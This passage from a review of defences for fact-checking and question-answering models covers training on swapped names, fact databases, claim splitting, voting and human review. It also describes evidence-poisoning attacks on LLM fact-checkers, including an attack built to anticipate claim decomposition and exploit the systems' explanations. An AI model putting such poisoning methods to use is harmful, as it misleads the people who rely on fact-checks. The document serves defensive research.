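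They then tried two ways of training BERT on altered questions. Both add a term to the loss:

L = L(original questions) + λ · L(altered questions).

The correct response to every altered question is "no answer". λ sets how much these questions count, and 0.25 worked best. Data augmentation swaps the names at random, while adversarial training searches for swaps that make the current model err and trains the model on those.

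A model could pass the test by memorising the names on the lists, so Welbl and colleagues repeated the attack with names that were absent from training. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions under the largest search. For NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, they used a smaller BERT.

| Training | SQuAD2.0, familiar names | SQuAD2.0, new names | NewsQA, familiar names | NewsQA, new names |
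|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 51.7% | 37.3% | 36.2% |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 20.7% | 20.8% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 23.8% | 29.1% | 28.5% |

The protection was almost as strong for new names. Random swaps worked better than carefully chosen ones, perhaps because adversarial training overfitted the model to the attacks it found.

After augmentation, the overall F1 score on SQuAD2.0 stayed at 76.5, but F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on questions with an answer and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on questions without one. The model had become more likely to reply "no answer". This probably explains part of its resistance, since that reply defeats the attack whether or not the model detected the wrong name. Adversarial training lowered the score on answerable questions by less than one point. On NewsQA, by contrast, augmentation caused no loss, while adversarial training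 lowered the score by 2.7 points.

Welbl and colleagues found that augmentation also helped against an edit it wasn't designed for. On Jia and Liang's paragraphs with a distracting sentence, it raised BERT's F1 score from 66.0 to 70.3.

Another of their experiments suggests why models learn to neglect names. They trained BERT on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as one person for a "who" question, and tested it on passages that contained several. In training, the model could succeed by picking the only person in the text. Augmenting the training data with artificial swaps raised its F1 score from 63.1 to 66.6 for people and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. But when the training passages resembled the test passages, the model scored 78.1 and 80.5 without augmentation. A developer may therefore gain more from ordinary training texts that mention several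 mayors than from artificial swaps.

A better starting model helps too. RoBERTa, with no special defence, was vulnerable on 34.5% of the SQuAD2.0 questions, 20 points fewer than BERT.

### From questions to evidence

Welbl and colleagues tested accurate passages paired with questions that contained a wrong name. An attack on the evidence puts the wrong name in the passage instead and leaves the claim unchanged. The model has to detect a mismatch in both cases, so the method should carry over. Developers could swap names in the evidence and train the verifier to classify the altered passage as no longer supporting the claim.

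Training on altered claims may not by itself teach a model to handle altered evidence. Aarnes and Setty's language model became worse at handling altered numbers in evidence after training on altered numbers in claims. Training directly on altered evidence is safer, using VitaminC for changed facts and Atanasova and colleagues' shortened evidence for missing details.

Altered evidence is harder to label than altered questions. Welbl and colleagues could label every altered question "no answer" and be right most of the time. After a swap in the evidence, the correct verdict may be "refuted" or "not enough information". Software can avoid having to choose by using a single label, "not supported", for both. The training set also needs swaps that don't change the verdict, such as a different harbourmaster, or the verifier may learn to reject any passage with an unexpected name. Training or masking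 that makes a model ignore names altogether would prevent it from detecting the swaps.

Some training methods instead target verifiers that rely on the claim's wording. Liu and colleagues' method, CLEVER, subtracts the output of a model given only the claim from the output of one given both the claim and the evidence, so the result should depend mostly on the evidence. On claims without the usual give-away phrases, CLEVER was at least 5.85 points more accurate than several earlier methods. It should help less with a verifier that uses the evidence but misses the changed name.

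### Looking the facts up

Training can teach an article classifier only which names look out of place. Jawahar and colleagues tried to give their RoBERTa classifier some facts as well:

1. Software finds the people, organisations and places in the article and looks them up in YAGO 4, a public database. The database stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as a company, "founded by" and a person.
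2. The software joins the facts it finds into a graph, with a node for each name and each relation.
3. A graph convolutional network represents each node as a list of numbers and updates it from the nodes connected to it.
4. The detector averages the representations of the names, combines the result with RoBERTa's representation of the text, and labels the article altered or untouched. It also marks the names it considers altered.

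The update in the third step is

h′ᵥ = f((1/|N(v)|) Σ W hᵤ + b),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, |N(v)| is their number, f is a fixed function, and the network learns W and b in training. After one update, the numbers for a company reflect the relations attached to it, and after two they also reflect the people and places at the other end of those relations.

The articles came from RealNews, a large news collection, and averaged about 600 words. Jawahar and colleagues chose the new names at random from the collection's 5,000 rarest, at random from its 5,000 most frequent, or with GPT-2. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

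| Source of the new names | One name: text only | One name: text and facts | Up to three names: text only | Up to three names: text and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest names | 67.1% | 68.3% | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| Most frequent names | 65.6% | 67.2% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-2 | 67.1% | 65.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% |

Adding the facts raised accuracy by less than two points at best, and in two of the six comparisons accuracy fell slightly. The detector found at most 14% of the altered names, though when it marked a name as altered, it was right at least 74% of the time.

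One reason is that YAGO covered only about 10% of the names in a typical article. Among altered articles whose new names were all missing from YAGO, Jawahar and colleagues found that the detector with facts caught 62% and RoBERTa alone caught 52% when GPT-2 had supplied one new name. They suggest that facts about the other, unaltered names helped. But the detector with facts was less accurate than RoBERTa on the full test, so it must have made about 435 more errors on the remaining 4,698 articles, of which 4,000 were untouched. Much of the apparent gain probably came from labelling more articles as altered overall.

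A bigger database would help with famous people and old facts, but it couldn't contain a port reopening from last Monday, and a small-town mayor may never get an entry. Even a prime minister's entry lists offices and birthplace, not every building the prime minister has opened. Live search fills these gaps much better, as Chen, Huang and Dhingra found with week-old news, but it brings back the risk that somebody has altered the pages it finds.

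Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2019 that journalists and bystanders build a shared graph of news events, recording the subject, action, object, time and location of each. Anyone at the port on Monday could enter Costa's name within minutes, but an attacker could enter Hartwick's just as quickly. They acknowledge this weakness, call the idea a "straw man solution", and didn't build or test it.

### Splitting the claim into smaller questions

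Some recent systems split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. The searches may then miss a false passage written about the whole claim, or the passage may answer only one of the questions. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection this gives by comparing a simple system, which searches for the whole claim at once, with two that split it, DEFAME and InFact. All three used GPT-4o-mini.

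The test covered only claims that each system had judged correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if it changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse. With the largest amount of false evidence in the main test, an earlier attack succeeded on 57.4% of claims against the simple system, compared with 42.4% against DEFAME and 45.3% against InFact.

He and colleagues then built an attack that anticipates the smaller questions these systems split a claim into. It succeeded on 63.6% of claims against DEFAME and 59.9% against InFact, close to its 65.7% against the simple system. Splitting the claim had worked mainly because earlier attackers hadn't prepared for it. The new attack also benefited from the explanations that the systems give for their verdicts, which is a problem because human reviewers need them.

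He and colleagues tested additional defences, using less false evidence. Rewording the claim before the search lowered the new attack's success rate from 42.4% to 39.4% for DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% for InFact. A filter that discards passages that are suspiciously similar to one another lowered it to about 26% for both. They call existing defences ineffective, which is too harsh on the filter. But genuine reports of the same event also resemble one another, so such a filter could discard good evidence.

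These attacks used fabricated passages. Splitting the claim could help in a different way against a single changed name, because the question "Who reopened the port?" makes the system check a name it might otherwise skip. But in the closest test, splitting the claim didn't reliably help against the altered documents of Wang and colleagues.

### Instructions, votes and larger models

The simplest defence is to tell the model to check that the claim and the evidence are about the same person before judging the claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a study from November 2026, told its models to treat a passage as irrelevant if its subject only shared a name with the claim's subject, and to check the speaker of a quoted statement separately from its content. Every judge received the same instructions, so the study doesn't show how much difference they made.

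The study compared ways of using more computation to check 300 real-world claims. Each system received the same fixed evidence, which mixed passages annotators had written for the claim with passages from other claims. In one system, the Tribunal, language models fill several roles. Two propose quotations for or against the claim, software checks that the quotations are genuine, and an auditor decides what each quotation establishes without being told which side it is meant to help. If no quotation passes, the Tribunal gives no verdict.

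| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Definite verdicts given | Definite verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Majority of five answers, 9 billion | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, 9 billion in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |

Replacing the 9-billion-parameter model's verdict with the Tribunal's, whenever the Tribunal reached one, gave 195 correct verdicts, about as many as the majority vote. Both methods used at least five times as much text as a single answer.

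The larger model scored lower because it more often answered "not enough information". For example, one claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but called the men only "the pair". The smaller model answered "supported", which matched the reference label, while the larger one answered "not enough information" because the names were missing.

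The stricter model would be harder to attack by deleting or replacing a name. But it gave the right verdict on only 44 of the 105 claims that the evidence supported, compared with 72 for the smaller model. This may not be a general difference between small and large models, because the study's prompts were developed with the smaller model and all the models ran without reasoning before they answered.

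The instructions didn't prevent every mix-up. In a version of the test without the relevant evidence, the 9-billion-parameter auditor checked the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. It treated an unrelated passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365 as proof that the claim was false. The software didn't reject the quotation because it was genuine.

A swapped name would pass the same software check, because the false name is in the altered passage. Asking a model five times has a similar limit, since all five answers rely on the same passage. This study tested neither method on altered evidence, and the gains it reports are on ordinary claims.

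### Histories, sources and people

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its pages, so a fact-checker could compare the passage it retrieves with older versions and flag a name that changed recently. This defence appears to be untested. It would have to distinguish attacks from many honest changes, such as a new mayor's name or a corrected mistake. Such edits are common enough to supply most of VitaminC, a large dataset. Comparing versions also can't help when the name was wrong from the start or the website doesn't publish its earlier versions.

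Comparing independent sources is more promising, because an attacker then has to alter several of them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) prompts a research agent to treat what it finds as unverified until a primary source or reliable independent evidence confirms it. But it is hard to know which sources are independent. Metales and colleagues count copies once, which helps against copied falsehoods but misses most reports that journalists have reworked from a common source. Wang and colleagues record each document's publisher and publication time and link documents that share a source. They offer these links for future research and don't test them as a defence.

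Another cross-check compares the evidence with what the model learned in training. Sun and colleagues use whichever of the two gives more stable answers, with modest gains, but this helps little when the training data contained nothing about Ana Costa.

A human reviewer could check a name by telephoning the town hall, and outside information helped the volunteer in a small test by Schuster, Shah and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how many swapped names reviewers catch when they work with a fact-checking program, and the program could mislead them. The November 2026 study cites an experiment in which people did worse with a convincing but wrong explanation than with no help, and retrieved passages were a safer aid. Reviewers can't spend hours on every claim, so it would make sense to send them the cases in which the verdict depends on one name in one source.

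The table lists the defences with the edit each one addresses. The gains come from different tests and aren't comparable with one another.

| Defence | Edit it addresses | Measured gain | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on randomly swapped names (Welbl and colleagues) | Wrong name in a question | Vulnerable questions fell from 51.7% to 20.7% with new names | F1 on answerable questions fell by 4.9 points |
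| Training on contrastive evidence (VitaminC) | Decisive fact changed in the evidence | Label-flip rate rose by 26 to 30 points | Less than one point lost on FEVER |
| Training on shortened evidence (Atanasova and colleagues) | Decisive detail deleted | BERT's macro-F1 rose by up to 16.8 points | No noticeable loss on ordinary tests |
| Subtracting a claim-only model (CLEVER) | Any change that the verifier misses because it relies on the claim's wording | At least 5.85 points over several earlier methods | Should help less if the verifier overlooks the name |
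| Database of facts (Jawahar and colleagues) | Names replaced throughout an article | Less than two points | Covers about 10% of names; probably more false alarms |
| Crowdsourced graph (Zhou and colleagues) | False details in new stories | Untested | Attackers can edit it too |
| Splitting the claim (He and colleagues) | Fabricated passages about the whole claim | Attack success of 42% to 45%, compared with 57% for a simple system | An attack designed for it succeeded on 60% to 64% |
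| Counting copies once (Metales and colleagues) | False report repeated in other words | phi4 accepted 14% of false claims instead of 67% | Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer true claims |
| Choosing between memory and evidence by stability (Sun and colleagues) | Altered evidence on familiar subjects | Up to 6.6 points over the next-best method | Ten model calls per claim; little use for unknown people |
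| Majority of five answers (*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*) | None tested; ordinary errors | 10 more correct verdicts out of 300 | About five times the computation |
| Instructions to match names | Evidence about the wrong person or thing | Effect not measured separately | A strict model may reject good evidence that omits a name |
| Edit histories | Recent change to a page | Untested | Would also flag honest updates |
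| Human review | Any | Not measured for name swaps | Slow; a wrong explanation can mislead the reviewer |
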